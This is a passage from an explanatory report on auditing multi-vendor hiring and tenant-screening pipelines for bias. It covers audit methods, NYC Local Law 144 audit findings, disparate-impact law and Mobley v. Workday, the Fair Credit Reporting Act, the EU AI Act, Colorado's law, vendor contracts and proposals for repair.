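Even then, the average doesn't show which company should fix the gap, since either could close it completely on its own. There is a good argument for changing the score if dismissed cases don't predict missed rent. But changing the broker's data might help more people if the broker's other customers also use scores that count every entry.

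### Which method finds which failure

| Method | Wrong records | Unequal noise | Double counting | Overlapping filters | Repeated rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's component test | Only with a check against the original source | Yes, if the vendor learns later outcomes | Only within its own product | No | Only if the vendor links applicants across customers |
| Test at each step | No | Only with later outcomes | No | Yes | No |
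| Correspondence audit | Rarely | No | No | Only for checks that work on invented people | Partly, if the same invented person applies widely |
| End-to-end comparison | Only as an unexplained gap | Only as an unexplained gap | Only as an unexplained gap | Only as an unexplained gap | Only with linked records |
| Replay | Yes, with the correct record to substitute | Partly, with better data to substitute | Yes | Yes | Only with many decision-makers' models |

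A replay can detect the most failures but requires the most cooperation. It can't predict how a leasing agent would respond to a different score, so the auditor would still need an experiment or real decisions to learn that. An end-to-end comparison is a sensible first step because it is cheap and can show that something is wrong. Even if it finds no gap between two groups, wrong records could still be harming individuals in both.

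### Local Law 144 in practice

New York City requires a kind of component test for hiring software under Local Law 144. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for gaps by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

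New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Read literally, the law might not require an employer that gave equal weight to scores from three vendors to audit any of them. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that when a product combines a résumé parser, a ranking model and a threshold, it is also unclear whether the audit should test one part or all of them together.

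Few employers have published audits. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a finding that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report finding audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies after hundreds of hours of searching, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. The others may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law, a problem researchers call "null compliance".

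Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They came from 44 reports, which 31 organisations had posted on their own websites, as the city keeps no public collection. The researchers found several reasons to doubt that the audits describe what happens to a particular employer's applicants:

- **Pooled data.** An auditor may combine data from many employers that use the same tool, and from different jobs. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same calculations.
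- **Test data.** Auditors may use other data if there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which could show nothing about the product.
- **Unrealistic cut-offs.** For tools that produce scores, auditors report how many people in each group scored above the median. Employers set their own cut-offs, often somewhere else. A score that gives parity at the median but a wide gap at a higher cut-off would do perfectly on this measure.

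The pymetrics results show that pooling can hide large gaps at individual positions, so the first of these problems is probably serious.

About 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This may be less serious than it sounds, because each audit reports ratios for many groups and combinations of groups. In an earlier collection of 13 reports that Gerchick and colleagues describe, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. If an audit has 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. The published results may also be better than average, since an employer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

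Enforcement has been weak. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reached a similar conclusion about enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

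DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These changes could improve compliance without making the required test more informative. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), its plan for rule changes from July 2026 to June 2027, lists no amendment to the hiring-tool rules.

### Missing groups, small samples and changing products

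Every method that uses real applicants depends on knowing their groups, and many people don't state theirs. In 83% of the New York audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, s of them selected, and x people in the audit have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

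s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose an employer selected 50% of group A and 180 of 400 known applicants from group B, or 45%. The impact ratio is 0.90. If another 100 applicants have no recorded group, group B's rate could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. The lower limit assumes that all 100 belong to group B and that the employer rejected them all, while the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. If group A's rate stays at 50%, the ratio could be as low as 0.72.

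By this method, 70% of the published impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing people were divided among groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many people with no recorded group the employer selected. If it selected 45 of the 100 in the example, at most 55 unselected people could be added to group B. Group B's lowest possible rate would then be 180 ÷ 455, or about 40%, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.79 instead of 0.72. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report how many people have no recorded group, but not how many of them the employer selected.

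Late steps have a different problem, which is that few people reach them. Suppose 80 finalists from group A and 20 from group B reach an interview, and the employer hires 40 from A and 8 from B. The impact ratio is 0.80, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.4. With 100 times as many people and the same rates, the interval would be 0.75 to 0.85. Pooling several years or employers enlarges the sample but may average over different cut-offs and applicants. Local Law 144 also lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so many audits have no result for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

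Products can also change between audits. Vendors retrain models and employers move thresholds, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that the rules don't make clear which changes require a new test. Gerchick and colleagues found follow-up reports in 2024 for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Even with those 13, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a different result came from new applicants or a new version of the tool, because the reports gave no version number. Some employers had also replaced the old report at the same web address.

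Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a fictional employer whose vendor buys the company that built its matching model. The model in use no longer matches the one in the fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that the software is filtering out some groups more often, nobody can tell whether the problem began before the purchase. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend testing at least every quarter and recording the version and thresholds used for each decision. Without those records, an auditor could test only the current pipeline, because there would be no way to replay the one that rejected Ana.

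## How the law divides responsibility among the companies in a pipeline

To challenge her rejection, Ana Torres would first have to decide whom to hold responsible. A broker sold the record of her dismissed eviction case, a screening company turned it into a score, and the landlord chose the cut-off. The laws that might help applicants like her cover different parts of that sequence and apply to different companies.

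| Law | What it examines | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (US, jobs) | One hiring practice, or the whole process if its parts can't be separated | Employers, and possibly vendors acting for them |
| Fair Housing Act (US, housing) | A practice that makes housing unavailable | Landlords and some screening companies |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | The report on one person | Companies that compile reports, supply the data or use the reports |
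| Local Law 144 (New York City, jobs) | The hiring tool | Employers |
| AI Act (European Union) | The AI system as sold, and how the buyer uses it | Providers and deployers, with some duties for suppliers of parts |
| Colorado's AI law | Automated tools that influence important decisions | Developers and deployers |

### A fair total does not excuse an unfair step

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978, an employer first compares the groups' selection rates for the whole hiring process. If the overall rates show adverse impact, the employer should then examine each component. If they don't, the agencies usually won't scrutinize the components. Lawyers call this the "bottom line" approach. The Guidelines are fairly clear about this order, although Sharma and Molamohammadi describe it as unclear whether the four-fifths rule applies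 at screening, interviews or final hiring.

The Guidelines limit only which cases the agencies will pursue. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court decided that a fair overall result does not protect an employer from a lawsuit over one unfair step in its selection process. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written test, then chose from those who passed.

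| Step | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42%) | 35 of 206 (17%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, of all candidates | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

Black candidates did better overall, but four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The court held, by five votes to four, that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had excluded. The dissenting justices objected that the employees' own case relied on group figures, so the state should have been able to answer with group figures too. Accepting that objection, though it is logical, would have left people with no claim against a bad test whenever a later step favoured others in their group.

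An employer can defend an unequal step by showing that it is related to the job. Under *Teal*, however, it cannot defend a résumé filter with a ratio of 0.8 by pointing to an interview step with a ratio of 1.25. The women who failed the manager's step in Parasurama and Ipeirotis's simulation could challenge it even though the process as a whole favoured women, and the employer would have to justify the manager's standard. An employer would take a similar legal risk if it let an early step be unequal to improve its final choices, which is sometimes the best strategy in Emelianov and colleagues' model.

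In *Teal*, failing the test ended a candidate's chances. It is less clear how the ruling applies when an employer averages several vendors' scores, since a high score from one vendor can make up for a low score from another.

### When the parts cannot be separated

A person who sues usually has to name the practice that caused the gap. The Supreme Court required this in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), and Congress kept the requirement when it amended Title VII in 1991 but added an exception. If the person suing can show that the elements of a decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

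The exception could matter a lot when components interact. Suppose an employer buys a broker's records and a score that create a gap in selection rates only when used together. An applicant would struggle to show that one product caused the gap, because replacing either would close it. If the court treated the two as one practice, the applicant could use their combined impact ratio as evidence against that practice.

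The employer would probably reply that the products can be separated because they come from different companies and an auditor can switch them one at a time. The applicant could answer that the products' effects still can't be separated. The words "for analysis" seem to support the applicant, but courts have not settled how they apply to software from several vendors.

Missing records might also make a process inseparable. If an employer logged only its final decisions, nobody could calculate a ratio for each step, and the applicant could argue for treating the process as a whole. An employer with logs of each step could instead confine the dispute to the step that caused the gap, so employers have a practical reason to ask vendors for logs.

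### Disparate-impact liability in December 2026

*Teal* and the 1991 provision concern disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Under Title VII, the applicant must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative that would cause less disparity.

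That is still the statute, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 announced a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September 2025.

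In June 2026 the Justice Department went further. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. It argued that employers respond by making decisions based on race, and it proposed three corrections:

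- An employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Background checks and aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related.
- The applicant must prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
- The applicant must produce evidence of an available alternative that works equally well and has less impact.

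The second correction would be especially hard to satisfy in a pipeline, because a scoring vendor could blame the broker's records, the broker could blame the score's formula, and both could blame the employer's cut-off. The first correction would make it easier to defend a check that is sensible in principle but relies on badly matched records.

The opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it, and not the courts, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Crowell & Moring warns employers that applicants can still sue and that defendants will probably use the Justice Department's arguments. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, presumably because an employer that relied on it could lose in court.

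The EEOC has since been removing its older guidance. It rescinded two documents in June, and *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that it voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records. The Uniform Guidelines may be next. The EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the EEOC's bottom-line policy and its support for the four-fifths rule, but not *Teal*, the 1991 provision or New York's separate requirement to publish impact ratios.

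The Department of Housing and Urban Development also proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations in January 2026, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers such claims. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed dropping disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination. Borrowers are in a weaker position than renters because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows these claims.

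### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits matter more as federal agencies withdraw. The most important one for hiring vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected each time (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). He says some rejections came within hours.

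Workday isn't the employer, so the court first had to decide whether the law applied to it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim that Workday was its customers' "agent" to proceed. She found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. Her reasoning depended heavily on how much the software decided. A vendor that only passed on records would be harder to describe as an agent, a distinction similar to the one between the SafeRent and CrimSAFE rulings in housing.

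Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified an age-discrimination collective, which allowed other applicants over 40 to join. At that stage she treated Workday's scoring as a unified policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

In June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law even from applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in their work history. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims,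 according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday had argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree.

No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse to let the plaintiffs sue for nationwide classes and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday argues that:

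- Two different companies built the three disputed features, using different training data.
- Each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them.
- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge whether Workday was their agent only job by job.
- For most people in the collective, there is no evidence that the features scored them at all.

Workday cites the complexity of the pipeline as a defence against a group lawsuit. If Judge Lin accepts this argument, applicants may have to sue over each employer separately, with less data and money for each case. The pymetrics results partly support Workday, because they varied so much between positions. But an applicant who sued alone might never discover a large gap at the position she applied for.

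Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say its system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, most applications would end in rejection or silence at both kinds of employer. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by group for similar jobs. Workday says the data that the plaintiffs' expert received did not include applicants' ages, which would be a further problem for the age claim.

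The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act can and cannot fix

The Fair Credit Reporting Act deals with reports on individuals and has no test for group fairness, so a screening company could comply with it while its scores produced an impact ratio of 0.5. But the Act covers companies further up the pipeline than most discrimination law does, and someone like Ana can use it without proving that anyone else had the same problem.

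A company that compiles a consumer report must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If Ana disputes an entry, the company must investigate free of charge, generally within 30 days. A reseller that only passes on another agency's report can send the dispute to that agency. Companies that supply data to the reporting agencies must also investigate disputes the agencies forward to them.

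Ana's landlord has separate duties. After rejecting her because of a report, the landlord must name the company that supplied it and explain her rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. An employer must also give the applicant a copy before acting on the report, so the applicant has a chance to correct a falsely reported conviction while the job is still open.

The Act also requires a company to show Ana the information in her file and, in most cases, its sources, but it exempts most risk scores. Lenders must disclose the credit scores they used, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give specific reasons for a denial. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough, so a lender that buys a score has to get usable reasons from its vendor. Landlords and employers have no equivalent federal duty, so they can more easily buy a result they can't explain.

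Whether the Act covers a company's data depends largely on how the data is used. A reporting agency is a company that regularly gathers or evaluates information about people, for pay, to supply reports to others. The information counts as a consumer report if the buyer uses it, or the seller expects it to be used, to judge eligibility for credit, insurance, a job or something similar. A list of addresses may therefore be covered when it is sold for tenant screening but not when it is sold to an advertiser. This helps explain why only 4% of the brokers registered in California said they were subject to the Act.

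In December 2024 the CFPB proposed closing part of this gap. A broker that sold people's credit histories, credit scores, debt payments or incomes would generally have counted as a reporting agency, whatever the buyer planned to do with the data. The proposal would also have covered names and addresses that credit bureaus had collected for their reports. The CFPB withdrew it in May 2025, so whether a broker counts as a reporting agency still depends largely on what it knows, or admits, about its customers' purposes.

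*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which job applicants filed in January 2026, concerns whether the Act also covers AI hiring scores. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether scoring tools create reporting duties that vendors have not acknowledged. If Eightfold gathers or evaluates information about applicants and sells employers the result, its scores look rather like consumer reports. Eightfold would have a better defence if its software only analysed information the applicant and the employer had already provided, as an employer's own spreadsheet might.

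A ruling for the applicants would give people a right to see and dispute the underlying information even if they could not prove discrimination. That right would complement *Mobley*, which could make a vendor liable for group disparities but would not by itself let applicants correct their files.

### The European Union and Colorado

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. It classifies systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A lender's credit model and fraud check could therefore face different rules even though either can block a loan. Tenant screening isn't named in the high-risk category, although some rent scores might count as credit assessments.

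Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. The Act also requires a company that supplies a tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs, with an exception for some open-source components.

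This fits a real pipeline better than Local Law 144 does, but the provider's duties still apply to an AI system as a product. If an employer combines three products from three providers, each provider can document its own system while nobody tests the combination. A broker that sells plain court records, with no AI, may also fall outside the rule for component suppliers.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems.

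The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, already covers some scoring vendors. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied her score to the bank. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the regulation if the buyer "draws strongly" on it. The vendor can then owe duties directly to the applicant. Judge Lin's reasoning about Workday is similar, because both courts considered how much of the decision the buyer had left to the vendor in practice.

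Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems' impact. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on notice, explanations of adverse decisions, correction of wrong data and human review, and requires developers to give their customers documentation. It could help someone whose record is wrong, but is less likely to uncover a group disparity that arises from accurate records.

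Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026, Connecticut has not let employers use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. The rule keeps responsibility with the employer but does not give the employer any new access to the vendor's system.

### Liability without access

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that the law itself creates a mismatch between liability and control. Employers are liable for systems they did not build and cannot inspect, while vendors control the systems but have few duties to disclose how they work. In their view, the law assumes that an employer controls hiring from beginning to end, and where that assumption is false, the law fails to close some gaps in accountability and creates others.

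They divide the problem into four parts, which they call convolutions:

| Problem | Meaning | Example in a hiring pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Nobody can find the bias by testing components separately | A parser, a ranking model and a cut-off each pass their own tests |
| Attribution | Nobody can tell which component caused a known disparity | The vendor blames the cut-off and the employer blames the model |
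| Remediation | The party that must fix the problem lacks the means | The employer can't change the vendor's model |
| Accountability | No party has both the view and the control to make the whole system fair | Each company meets its own obligations, but the disparity remains |

When the companies in a pipeline define fairness differently, each can say that its component is fair even though nobody has chosen a standard for the whole system. In one example, a résumé parser does not use applicants' group membership, a ranking model is designed to achieve demographic parity, and the employer checks its cut-off with the four-fifths rule.

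They base their argument on a review of research and an analysis of legal texts. They did not measure how often employers ask vendors for information and fail to get it, or how often a disparity goes uncorrected because responsibility is split. They describe a version of Colorado's law that the state has since replaced. They acknowledge that their proposed remedies are starting points that nobody has tested in practice.

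The claim that vendors have access without duties also looks too broad. SafeRent paid to settle a housing case although it was not the landlord, and Workday has failed to get *Mobley* dismissed. Credit bureaus have had legal duties regarding accuracy for decades. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that Equifax agreed to pay $100 million over a coding error that sent lenders inaccurate credit scores for three weeks in 2022. Vendor liability is easiest to establish when, as in the Equifax case, the mistake lies in one company's product. Sharma and Molamohammadi's argument is stronger for disparities that no single component produces.

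### Can contracts close the gap?

Companies can agree to share information and costs without waiting for legislation. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, recommends asking vendors for bias-testing documents and contractual assurances. An employer can also demand an indemnity, a promise that the vendor will cover certain losses, which gives the vendor a financial reason to test its product. A large customer may also be able to insist on audit access.

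How much an indemnity covers depends on the wording of the contract. Suppose a landlord pays a screening company $4,000 a year, and the contract caps the indemnity at one year's fees. If a discrimination case costs the landlord $100,000, the indemnity covers 4% of that. A landlord with four apartments has little chance of negotiating a higher cap.

Interactions between products are harder to cover in a contract. If a new broker and a new score cause a disparity only when used together, each vendor can show that its product passed the agreed test, so the buyer may have no claim against either. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that contracts say in advance who pays when components interact badly, who must fix the problem and by when. A buyer could also tie the vendors' obligations to the impact ratio of the whole pipeline, but vendors would reasonably object to guaranteeing a result that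 also depends on the buyer's cut-off and on who applies.

Contracts also tend to link only companies that deal with each other directly. Ana's landlord has an agreement with the screening company but probably none with the broker that sold her eviction record to that company. TransUnion's screening subsidiary allegedly accepted that kind of data "AS IS", meaning without a warranty, so any warranty it gave a landlord might not have been backed by one from its supplier. Ana is not a party to any of these contracts, and an indemnity could cover her landlord's lawsuit costs without getting her an apartment.

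Contracts between vendors and their customers work best alongside a law that lets applicants sue both. Each company then has a reason to insist on records from the other, because either might have to pay. If applicants can sue only the customer, the vendor can keep its formula secret and charge the customer extra for contractual promises.

### Proposals for disclosure and repair

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm in an AI supply chain. The distinction is useful because a company that provides one response may not provide the others.

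| Response | Meaning | What it could mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Someone stops the harm | The landlord disregards the dismissed case |
| Repair | Someone corrects the harm | The broker and every vendor fix her record, and the landlord reconsiders her application |
| Reparation | Someone compensates the person harmed | A company pays for her lost fees and higher rent |
| Prevention | Someone reduces the harm before it happens | The broker checks how cases ended before selling them |

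Which of these a person gets depends partly on how much power they have. Hopkins and colleagues observe that consumers often see little of what happens upstream, whereas large business customers can influence their suppliers. A national employer could probably make a vendor change its product, while Ana can do little more than dispute an entry. The SafeRent settlement paid some renters and changed future reports, but it couldn't return the apartments they had lost.

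Sharma and Molamohammadi mostly propose measures for prevention and repair. They want vendors to disclose which definition of fairness each product uses, how they tested it and where it may conflict with other products. Auditors would test components separately and together. Employers would tell applicants which stages use automated screening, offer human review and re-examine past candidates after discovering a bias. Employers would also decide in advance how large a disparity must be for them to suspend the system and return to manual screening.

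Re-examining past candidates would be the most useful of these to people already rejected, and probably the most expensive. The employer would need the old inputs and settings, and the job might no longer exist. An employer could at least invite the affected people to reapply for a fresh assessment, which would cost less than reconstructing every decision.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act already contains a small repair mechanism of this kind. When a reporting company deletes an entry after a dispute, the consumer can ask it to notify anyone who received the report for employment in the past two years, or for another purpose in the past six months. If Ana had a false judgment removed from her file, she could have the correction sent to every landlord who had received the report in the past six months, but none of them would have to reopen her application.
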